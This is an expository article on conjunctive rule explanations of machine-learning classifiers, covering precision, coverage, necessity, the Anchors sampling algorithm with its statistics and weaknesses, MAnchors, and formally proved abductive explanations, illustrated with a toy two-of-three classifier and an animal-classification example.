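# Conjunctive rule explanations of classifiers and their fidelity to the model

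## What a conjunctive rule says about a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might take a loan application and return "good loan" or "bad loan", and a court might use one to predict from a prisoner's record whether the prisoner will be rearrested. The items in the description, such as age, credit score or number of prior convictions, are called features. Most classifiers learn from past data, and the result is often hundreds of decision trees added together or a neural network with millions of weights. Nobody can tell why such a model made a particular decision just by reading its trees or weights.

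A conjunctive rule is one way to give a readable reason for a classifier's prediction, in the form "if condition 1 and condition 2 and ... hold, the model predicts class c". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) produced such rules for a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. One rule states that if a person has no prior convictions and no prison violations, and their crime was not against property, the model predicts that they will not be rearrested. They call a rule an anchor when sampling indicates that it nearly always holds.

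Rules are appealing mostly because readers can see where they apply. The main alternative is a list of weights, one for each feature, which doesn't show how far it applies. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the word "not" gets a positive weight in a film review containing "not bad", but a reader can't tell from the weights that "not" has the opposite effect in "not good". The rule "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive" applies only where both words occur. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) mention health care and finance as fields where people need to understand individual predictions, and cite the use of anchors for a system that sorted COVID-19 patients by urgency and for vegetation maps. Many of the published examples and much of the argument come from criminal justice.

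### Features, conditions and inputs

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out the usual formal framework. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The input space contains every combination of those values, including combinations no one has ever observed, and the classifier is a function f from the input space to the classes. A condition restricts one feature to a value ("married") or a range ("credit score between 649 and 699"). A rule A joins several conditions with "and". Its value A(x) is 1 if input x satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise.

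The features in a rule can differ from the ones the model computes with. A text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers while the rule refers to words. For an image classifier, the rule's conditions may require certain patches to stay unchanged.

A very small classifier is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with a conjunctive rule. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. Of the eight possible inputs, written as three-digit strings, it outputs 1 on 110, 101, 011 and 111, and 0 on the other four.

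### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of the inputs satisfying a rule to which the model gives the rule's class. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. For a rule A with class c, and an input z drawn at random from a distribution D:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = c | A(z) = 1 )

coverage(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

When the rule explains one particular input x, the class c is simply f(x), the model's output on that input.

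Suppose D makes all eight inputs equally likely. Four of them have x1 = 1, and the classifier outputs 1 on all of those except 100. So the rule "if x1 = 1, the model predicts 1" has precision 3/4 and coverage 1/2. Adding the condition x2 = 1 leaves only 110 and 111. The classifier outputs 1 on both, so the longer rule has precision 1 and coverage 1/4.

Adding a condition to a rule never raises its coverage. It often raises precision, but not always. For example, adding x2 = 0 to x1 = 1 would have lowered precision to 1/2. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a rule can always reach precision 1 by being so specific that only the explained input satisfies it. Here that rule would be "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 1", with coverage 1/8. Such a rule is useless despite its perfect precision, so a precision figure is worth little without a coverage figure.

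### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A rule with precision 1 states a sufficient condition for a prediction, meaning that the classifier makes the prediction whenever the rule holds. A condition is necessary if the classifier never makes the prediction without it. The rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is sufficient for output 1 but not necessary, because 101 and 011 also get output 1.

Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make with a rule. A prisoner with no convictions who reads "no prior convictions, no prison violations, crime not against property, therefore predicted not to be rearrested" may well conclude that a single conviction would have reversed the prediction. The rule doesn't support this conclusion, because people with convictions may get the same prediction under another rule.

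Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, put both ideas on a scale from 0 to 1. Their probability of sufficiency is P( f(z) = c | A(z) = 1 ), and they prove that the precision of an anchor is exactly this quantity. Their probability of necessity turns the condition round: P( A(z) = 1 | f(z) = c ), the share of the inputs with class c that the rule accounts for. Anchors have no counterpart to it. Bayes' theorem ties necessity to the two earlier measures:

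necessity(A) = precision(A) × coverage(A) / P( f(z) = c )

In the small example, half of all inputs get output 1. The rule "x1 = 1" has necessity 3/4, while the more precise rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" has necessity only 1/2. Accounting for every output of 1 requires all three pair rules (x1 with x2, x1 with x3, and x2 with x3).

In ordinary logic, "output 1 requires the rule" and "without the rule, the output is not 1" are the same statement, but Watson and colleagues point out that the corresponding probabilities can differ. For the rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", half of the inputs with output 1 satisfy the rule, while two thirds of the inputs that fail the rule get output 0. Anyone who reports a degree of necessity therefore has to specify which probability they measured.

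Someone refused a loan often also wants to know what would have to change. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the prediction when their values vary and all others stay fixed. For example, the input 100 gets output 0. The values x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 together guarantee that output, and changing either one alone reverses it; *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches the same answers for an example with the same input and class. At 111, no single change reverses the output, but any two changes do. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) concludes that sufficiency and necessity give complementary answers, each often incomplete, and that looking for sufficiency alone can miss important features.

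### Precision depends on the inputs

All the figures so far assume that the eight inputs are equally likely, which is seldom true of real data. Suppose that x2 and x3 always agree, as two records of the same fact might, so that only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur, each a quarter of the time. The precisions change even though the classifier is the same.

| Rule for output 1 | Precision, eight inputs equally likely | Precision, x2 and x3 always agree |
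|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these data, "x2 = 1" appears to be a perfect explanation and "x1 = 1" appears to predict the output no better than a coin toss, although the classifier treats the three features identically. Readers can therefore interpret a precision figure only if they know which inputs it was measured on.

Naming a dataset does not determine a rule's precision either, because there are two ways to get inputs that satisfy the rule. For "x2 = 1", the first is to select the rows where x2 is already 1, which here gives 011 and 111 and a precision of 1. The second is to overwrite x2 with 1 in every row. The row 000 then becomes 010, which never occurs in the data and on which the classifier outputs 0, so precision falls to 3/4. Yu and colleagues define precision by restricting a distribution to the inputs that satisfy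 the rule, which corresponds to selecting. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the rule's values and sample the rest of the row as a whole, which corresponds to overwriting. The procedure that makes the altered copies of an input is called the perturbation distribution. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches and laid another image over the rest, and they describe the results as unrealistic.

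Breaking a correlation in the data can reveal which rules owe their precision to it. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (2021) notes that rules might capture patterns in the data distribution instead of patterns the model has learned, and scores rule sets again on altered data. One of its methods samples each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs. Applied to the data in which x2 and x3 agree, this method makes all eight inputs equally frequent, and the precision of "x2 = 1" drops from 1 to 3/4.

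### Rules about outputs and rules about labels

The statement "people with no prior convictions are predicted not to be rearrested" describes a model, and the evidence for it is the model's outputs. The similar-sounding statement "people with no prior convictions are not rearrested" is about the world, and only records of what happened to people can support it.

A rule can match the true labels more often than it matches the classifier's output, or less often. Suppose the true label in the three-feature example is the value of x1, so that the classifier is right on six of the eight inputs. The rule "if x1 = 1, then 1" matches the true label on every input it covers, but it matches the classifier's output on only 3/4 of them. The rule "if x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, then 1" matches the classifier's output on every input it covers and the true label on half of them.

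The kind of rule a procedure produces depends on the labels it is given. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) describes the standard practice for explaining a model, which is to replace the true labels with the model's predictions and fit the rules to those. The rules then inherit the model's mistakes, as an explanation of the model should, but they may be poor guides to the subject matter. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple linear models to the outputs of neural networks that predict numbers, and found several cases where a linear model that closely imitated the network predicted the real quantity worse than one fitted directly to the data. Those networks were not classifiers, but the same distinction applies to classifiers because a rule's agreement with the model and its accuracy on the true labels are measured separately.

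### Three standards of fidelity

People who call an explanation "faithful" may mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement about rules comes from sliding between them.

Output fidelity is how often a rule or surrogate gives the model's own answer on a stated distribution of inputs. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, that stands in for the original. For a single rule, output fidelity is just precision. For a surrogate g that answers on every input, it is the rate of agreement with the model f:

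fidelity(g, f; D) = P( g(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn from D

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write this measure equivalently as one minus the expected disagreement. In practice, researchers estimate it on data held back from training. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that a decision tree three levels deep agrees with a much larger tree-based model on 92.1% of such data, and that deeper trees would agree more often but produce more complex rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that the reader does not know which case they are in.

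Exact validity is stricter. A rule has it when there is no counterexample anywhere in the stated input space. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, gives the condition for a rule that fixes the features in a set F to their values in an input x:

for every input x′: if x′ agrees with x on all features in F, then f(x′) = f(x)

A sample cannot prove that a rule has no exceptions. If a rule's true precision is 0.999, a hundred random inputs that satisfy it will show no exception about nine times in ten. Proof needs access to the model's structure and a decision about which inputs count. The survey describes methods that require exact agreement only on plausible inputs. The choice of inputs matters in the small example, where the rule "if x2 = 1, the model predicts 1" is exactly valid over the four inputs where x2 and x3 agree, but not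 over all eight. The smaller space is the right one if x3 is a copy of x2 by definition, but not if the two merely happened to agree last year.

A rule has mechanistic fidelity if it corresponds to steps inside the model, which is tested by changing those steps. An exactly valid rule can lack this fidelity. For example, one program might compute the two-of-three function by adding up the features and checking whether the total reaches 2. Another might compare x1 with x2, return their value if they match, and otherwise return x3. The rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is exactly valid for both programs, but it describes a path through the second and no separate step of the first.

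If a rule is only known to match a classifier's outputs, it may not even involve the features the classifier uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a model that uses only one feature and a surrogate that uses only another. If the two features are perfectly correlated, the surrogate agrees with the model on all the data. They then constructed a similar example from bail records, starting with a model that used race and gender. Three rule sets approximated it with fidelities of 97.3%, 98.9% and 98.2% on held-out cases, and the first and third contained neither race nor gender.

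Rudin describes the opposite error, a rule that cites race for a model that depends only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Ribeiro and colleagues found race and gender in their rules for the rearrest model and concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail. Their inference is better supported than Rudin's warning might suggest. When their sampling overwrites a feature that the model ignores, the rule's precision does not change, so a condition on that feature has no advantage in the search. A rule fitted to recorded cases, by contrast, can gain precision from such a condition if the feature correlates with ones the model uses.

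A partial remedy is to compare what drives the surrogate's outputs with what drives the original model's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls this internal faithfulness and gives the example of overlap between the features that most affect each model's output. Despite the name, one can make the comparison entirely from outside, by varying inputs and observing outputs. It would expose a surrogate that relies on the wrong feature, but it could not distinguish the adding program from the comparing one.

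Testing whether a rule describes a model's internal computation requires intervening inside the model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines neural networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows. It counts a simple rule as faithful only if the rule closely matches a network's outputs and survives an intervention that preserves just the components the rule names. For one network, the rule was a weighted vote among the labelled rows, with the weights taken from a particular layer. Making those weights uniform cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49. Another network of nearly the same accuracy followed a different rule, assigning each new row to the class with the nearest average, and the voting rule applied to its internals lost about 40 percentage points. Even so, Biloš and colleagues do not present their rules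 as claims about internal computation. This caution is reasonable because breaking a component can show that the network needs it without showing that the component does what the rule describes.

Inspecting a model's internals without changing them gives even weaker evidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, measuring agreement by squared correlation, where 1 is perfect. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.718 for their answers and 0.451 for how much each answer shifted when a sentence was removed, though part of that gap arises because models easily agree on which answer is right. Among the models whose internals could be inspected, attention patterns (the weights that set how much each word counts in the computation) had a median agreement of 0.904, but they predicted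 almost nothing about which sentences changed the answer.

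## How Anchors finds a rule by sampling

Ribeiro and colleagues found the rule about prior convictions with an algorithm called Anchors. It only needs to submit inputs to a model and see which class comes back, so it works without access to the model's trees or weights. To explain a prediction, it holds a few of the input's feature values fixed, changes the others at random many times, and counts how often the model still gives the same class. If the class almost never changes, the fixed values become the rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline.

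### Making the altered copies

For tables, the replacement values come from real data. The version of Anchors in Alibi, an open-source library from Seldon, takes them from the training set, according to its documentation. Alibi also sorts each numerical feature into bins, such as tenths of the data. A numerical condition then keeps the feature within its bin instead of at its exact value, so rules contain conditions like "age between 28 and 37".

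For text, suppose the input is "This movie is not bad" and the candidate rule requires "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues keep those two words and replace some of the others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. One resulting sentence might be "This film is not bad".

The code that Ribeiro released works differently by default, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *A Sea of Words*. It independently replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2. The example might become "UNK movie UNK not bad", and Lopardo and colleagues caution that such meaningless sentences can fool a classifier. Alibi offers both methods and a third, in which a language model fills the gaps, either all at once or one word at a time. Filling them one at a time is slower but fits each new word to the ones before it.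 Two people can therefore run Anchors on the same review and model and get different precisions, and perhaps different rules.

For images, software cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels. Alibi fills the patches outside the rule with their average colour or with parts of another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues used the second method on a photograph that the image classifier Inception-V3 had labelled "beagle". The network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence for copies in which the dog was underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. They concluded that legs and a plausible setting affect the network's prediction less than they would affect a person's. That seems right, but a precision measured on such pictures is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn against comparing these explanations across images.

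The same word-replacement method can also expose a crude shortcut in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about a photograph. It correctly answered "dog" when asked what animal the picture featured, and the anchor for this answer was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured.

### The search for a broad rule

Many rules may pass the precision threshold, and Anchors looks for the one with the widest coverage:

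maximise coverage(A) subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The threshold τ allows a rule to fail on up to 5% of the altered copies. The δ allows up to a 5% chance that the samples were unusually favourable and the rule fails more often than that.

Anchors starts from the empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time, because there are too many possible rules to check them all. An input with 12 features has 4,096 subsets of conditions, and a sentence of 20 different words has over a million.

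For example, suppose the two-of-three classifier is given the input 110, for which it outputs 1, and all eight inputs are equally likely. The candidates in the first round are x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, with precisions 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4. None reaches 0.95, so the search keeps one of the best, say x1 = 1, and extends it. Adding x3 = 0 gives precision 1/2, while adding x2 = 1 gives precision 1 and coverage 1/4. The search then stops and returns "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1".

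It always stops eventually, because a rule that fixes every feature of the input has precision 1.

### Choosing between candidates with few samples

The search has to estimate the precisions in this example by querying the model. Queries can be slow or expensive, so it matters which candidates get them. Statisticians call allocating queries this way a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines pays best. Each candidate rule is a machine, each play is one query, and the payout is 1 if the model gives the original class and 0 otherwise.

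One approach is to sample all surviving candidates equally and drop the ones that fall behind. Another is to sample next the candidates whose selection is still in doubt. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) compared the two in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* and found strong evidence for the second. Anchors uses KL-LUCB, their method of this second kind.

KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of every candidate. If a share p of n samples has kept the original class, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of q for which

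n × KL(p, q) ≤ β, where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) measures how badly a true precision of q would fit the observed share p. A larger β gives wider bounds. At each step, the algorithm draws new samples for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops once the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. The chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ.

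In the example, x3 = 0 soon drops out. The other two conditions are exactly equal, so no amount of sampling could show which is better, and the comparison ends only because of the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1 and β held at ln 20, it ends after roughly 450 samples for each condition. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that near-ties can require very many samples and suggest a larger tolerance or a fixed limit.

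The chosen rule must still pass the threshold. If its lower bound is below τ and its upper bound above, the algorithm keeps sampling until one of them crosses. The simplest case is a rule for which every sample agrees with the original prediction. Then p = 1, the divergence reduces to −ln q, and the lower bound is

q = exp(−β/n)

With β = ln 20, about 3.0, the bound is 0.9497 after 58 agreeing samples in a row and 0.9505 after 59, so it takes 59 to pass 0.95. If one sample disagrees, it takes 113 samples in total.

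These figures are correct only if the number of samples is fixed in advance. Suppose a rule's true precision is just under 0.95. The chance that 59 samples all agree is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, which is within the allowed 5%. But if the rule is checked again at 113 samples, where one disagreement is acceptable, the chance of passing at least one check is about 5.8%. KL-LUCB checks many times and compares many candidates, so it needs a larger β and more samples. Seldon's source code recalculates β in every round from the number of candidates, the round number and δ.

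Alibi uses a separate formula for the final test against the threshold. Its code, as reproduced by the software security company Snyk, sets β to ln( (1 + (B − 1) × d) / δ ), where d is the number of features and B is the number of rules the search keeps at once. With B = 1, this is ln 20 again. With B = 10 and 12 features, it is about 7.7, and a rule needs 150 agreeing samples instead of 59. The formula accounts for the number of rules tested but not for repeated looks at the same rule, so the stated 95% confidence is best read as approximate.

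### Keeping several rules at once

Adding the best condition at each step can produce a poor rule. The condition that looks best on its own may need three others to reach the threshold, when two weaker-looking conditions would have reached it together. A search that keeps only one rule cannot undo an earlier choice. It also stops at the first rule that reaches the threshold, which tends to be short but may not have the widest coverage.

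Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which keeps the best B rules from each round and extends all of them in the next. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold. It discards any rule that covers less than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions cannot increase its coverage. They set B to 10 and ε to 0.1 and report that each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. They did not study how sensitive the results are to these settings.

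Users of the Alibi software may not get this version. Seldon's reference page *anchor base* lists a default beam width of 1, which gives the one-rule search that Ribeiro and colleagues had improved on. Alibi also defaults to 10,000 samples for estimating coverage and to batches of 100 queries. With batches of 100, the minimum of 59 samples never arises in practice.

### The results of 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a study with 26 people and a larger test with simulated users. They compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which draws altered copies in a similar way but fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions and shows that linear model's weights. They trained three models on each of three datasets, which covered income, rearrest and loans. The simulated user received the explanation of one prediction and used it to predict the model's outputs on new cases.

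Such a user should apply an anchor only when the new case satisfies the rule. LIME has no such limit, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two behaviours. A naive user applied LIME's weights to every case. A tuned user applied them only when the linear model was confident enough, and the researchers chose the cut-off so that precision matched that of anchors. Precision here is the share of the user's predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of cases on which the user made one. All figures are percentages.

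| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, 400 trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, 400 trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
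| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, 400 trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The naive user is a weak baseline for the large gap in precision, because that user predicts every case, while the user with an anchor makes no prediction on 71% to 99% of them. The comparison at equal precision is fairer to LIME, and there anchors have the higher coverage in four rows and LIME in five. But this comparison is too generous to LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues used the test data to set the cut-offs. The right cut-off ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user could not know it. The advantage of anchors in this test is therefore that users know when to apply them, rather than wider coverage.

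Two of the nine precisions are slightly below the 95% that the search required. This can happen without an error, because the search measures precision on altered copies and the table measures it on real, unseen cases.

A single anchor explains very little of a model. For the 400 trees that predicted rearrest, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed showing users a set of rules that complement each other. They add one rule at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most cases not yet covered. The resulting set always covers at least about 63% of the cases that the best possible set of the same size would cover. Ten rules chosen this way covered about half of all cases, which ten average rules would come close to only if they hardly overlapped.

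### Where the method struggles

Anchors become long when an input lies near the boundary between two classes. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the income model predicted that a married blue-collar worker earned more than $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to the input reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of the 12 features, including country, race, sex and occupation. Such a rule shows that the input is near the boundary, but it applies to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weights may be more useful here.

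The opposite can happen when one class is far more common than the other. If the model gives 97% of the altered copies the same class, the empty rule passes the threshold, and Anchors returns it with a coverage of 1. Alibi's documentation describes this as typical of very imbalanced datasets. The result is correct, since the model would almost certainly have given the same answer whatever the input, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants a reason for the prediction.

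Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, and the overlap must be small if both rules are precise, because every input in it is an exception to at least one of them. If each rule covers 10% of inputs with a precision of 0.95, the exceptions to both rules together, and therefore the overlap, make up at most 1% of inputs. This limit applies only if both precisions hold on the same distribution as the inputs in question. When two anchors conflict, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold.

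Bins also cause a practical problem when the model changes its answer inside one. Suppose a loan model does this at a credit score of 660, and the software has created a bin from 649 to 699. No condition on that bin can separate the two answers, and adding other conditions may not help. According to Alibi's documentation, the precision threshold sometimes cannot be reached for this reason, and the library then returns a rule that falls below it. Users should therefore check the reported precision before treating a rule as an anchor.

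### What theory shows about anchors for text

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether Anchors gives sensible answers for models so simple that the right explanation is obvious. They studied an idealised version that examines every possible set of words and uses each set's exact precision. It selects the shortest set with a precision of at least 0.95, and if several are equally short, the most precise of them. In their experiments, this version gave results very similar to the real software's. They assumed a classifier that uses word counts weighted by each word's rarity, so that replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it.

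They proved that if the model ignores a word, the idealised version never includes it in an anchor. This supports treating the words in a rule as evidence of what the model uses. However, the guarantee does not cover the real software, which estimates precision from samples and sometimes includes words the model ignores.

If a model calls a review positive only when it contains both "very" and "good", Anchors correctly returns exactly those two words for "Food is very good!". But if the review contains "very" five times, Anchors returns only "good".

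The cause is the way the software makes its copies. It tosses a separate coin for each occurrence of a word. If "very" occurs m times and the rule fixes only "good", the model's answer changes only when all m occurrences vanish together, which has probability 1/2^m. The precision of the rule "good" is therefore

precision = 1 − 1/2^m

With four occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 0.9375, which is too low, so the rule has to include "very". With five it is 0.969, and "good" alone passes. In 100 runs of the real software, the result was the same apart from some random variation. The rule "good" is correct for the altered copies, nearly all of which still contain "very". But a reader would expect the model to call "The food is good" positive, and it doesn't. LIME avoids this problem by deleting all occurrences of a word together. If Anchors did the same, the precision of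 "good" alone would be 1/2 however often "very" occurred.

A rule can also be correct but omit part of the model's logic. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested a model that answers "positive" if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", because that is the shortest sufficient rule. It returned the same rule for a model that checks only for "good", so the anchor doesn't distinguish the two models. LIME gave weight to all three words.

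The theory is mostly favourable for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a cut-off. Lopardo and colleagues showed that the anchor contains only words that push towards the prediction, added in order of weight times rarity until the precision is high enough. The proof replaces the true precision with an approximation based on the normal distribution. For a review with 100 different words, the bound on the approximation's error is at least 0.7, which rules out almost nothing. The evidence that the approximation works is therefore experimental, and Lopardo and colleagues report a very good fit even for short texts.

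They also compared the anchors that the software produced with the words that the theory predicts. They divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either, so 1 means the sets are identical. For a linear model, this ratio averaged 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on film reviews. On reviews that the model had classified with a confidence below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When the model is very confident, many different short rules pass the threshold and the software picks among them more or less at random, so a second run may well produce a different anchor.

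The same pattern appeared in neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficients with the network's partial derivatives, which measure how strongly its output responds to a small change in each word's value. The overlap averaged between 0.45 and 0.76 across all reviews and between 0.68 and 0.83 on those the networks were least confident about. They have no proof for networks, but conjecture that the result holds for any model with derivatives. If so, someone with access to the network could predict most anchors without sampling.

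Lopardo and Garreau also measured how well each method finds the words that contribute most to a linear model's decision. LIME did better and was much faster on long texts, taking 0.73 seconds for an average film review against 33.87 seconds for Anchors. The slower speed is a drawback of Anchors, but its lower accuracy matters less because an anchor is meant to be a short sufficient condition, not a ranking of words by importance.

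### Variants and language models

*Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020), as summarised by Lopardo and colleagues, addresses these weaknesses by changing how Anchors handles numbers and text. For tables, it replaces bins that hold equal shares of the data with the smallest number of intervals it finds that separate the classes, so a bin edge can fall where the answer changes. For text, it also allows rules that require a word to be absent, such as "contains 'good' and does not contain 'not'", which the original can't express.

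Another method takes rules from a surrogate instead of searching around each input. *ReasonX* trains a small decision tree to imitate the model and compares the tree's rules with anchors on 100 cases from the income data. With the threshold at 0.95, anchors had an average precision of 0.930, a coverage of 0.174 and a length of 2.66 conditions. The rules from a tree three levels deep had a precision of 0.979, a coverage of 0.694 and a length of 2.97 conditions. They also took about 0.01 seconds each instead of 0.3, not counting the initial set-up.

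These figures overstate the advantage of the tree. Anchors returned a rule for all 100 cases, but the tree did so for only 70, because the method gives no answer when the tree's prediction differs from the model's or its confidence is too low. The missing cases are probably the harder ones, for which anchors would also be narrow and less precise. Coverage for *ReasonX* rose from 0.607 to 0.694 as the required confidence went from 0.80 to 0.95, while the number of answers fell from 81 to 70. A fair comparison would score both methods on the same 70 cases. Still, the anchors' average of 0.930 is again below the threshold that the search was supposed to enforce.

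Yu and colleagues list several extensions of Anchors to other kinds of input and rule. Liu and Zhang's ReX (2025) adds the order of events in time, for models whose decisions depend on a history of inputs. Chiu, Le Ny and David (2023) use temporal logic for a similar purpose. ConLUX (2024) builds rules from concepts that people recognise instead of raw features.

Computing time is the main obstacle to using Anchors on language models, because Anchors must run the model separately on every altered copy. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. Explaining one classification with Anchors took 513 seconds on average. At that rate, explaining the 2,100 reviews in their test one after another would take more than 12 days.

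Their own method, MAnchors, saves work by reusing earlier searches. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule from partway through the search, with a precision of about 0.8. These rules are more general than finished anchors, so they are more likely to suit another input. For a new input, MAnchors finds the most similar stored input and replaces each condition in its rule with the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule based on "best" in a positive film review becomes a rule based on "nice" in another positive sentence. The ordinary search then continues, adding conditions until the rule passes the usual test. A bad match leads to a longer or narrower rule, but it should not lower the precision.

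On Llama 3, this cut the average time to 59 seconds, an 8.74-fold speedup, and used 87% fewer samples. The rules grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions on average, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, MAnchors was 4.56 times faster at classifying sentiment and 2.91 times faster at sorting news by topic. Coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on the first task and from 0.50 to 0.48 on the second. The speedup was smaller for models that take little compute to query, about twofold for tables and images.

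In these experiments, Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. Under the definition in both papers, a δ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold. Both methods would need more samples to reach the original 95% confidence, so they would probably take longer than the times above. Even with MAnchors, finding a rule for a single short review took about a minute on a model that is small by 2026 standards.

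## Rules that are proved to hold for every input

Anchors can only estimate how often a rule holds, by querying the model. A program that analyses the model's trees or weights can prove that a rule holds for every input.

An abductive explanation is a proven rule made of some of the input's feature values. The model gives the same class to every input that shares those values, and dropping any one of them would allow exceptions. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) note in *Why this and not that?* that it is also called a "sufficient reason" or "PI-explanation". PI stands for prime implicant, the term in logic for a conjunction that guarantees a formula and cannot be shortened. For the two-of-three classifier and the input 110, the only abductive explanation is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1".

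A rule may not be the shortest possible even if none of its conditions can be dropped. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fixing the first feature alone guarantees a prediction. Fixing the second and third features together also guarantees it, but fixing only one of those two does not.

### A pit viper and a toad

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) illustrate the method with a boosted tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. Boosted tree models add up scores from many small trees for each class and predict the class with the highest total. To keep the example small, they allowed only one tree per class and one question per tree, so the model uses only seven of the 17 features recorded for each animal.

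| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
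| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The pit viper's highest score is 0.0290, so the model correctly predicts "reptile". Anchors explained this prediction with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model also never uses hair or teeth, so those two conditions are irrelevant to the prediction.

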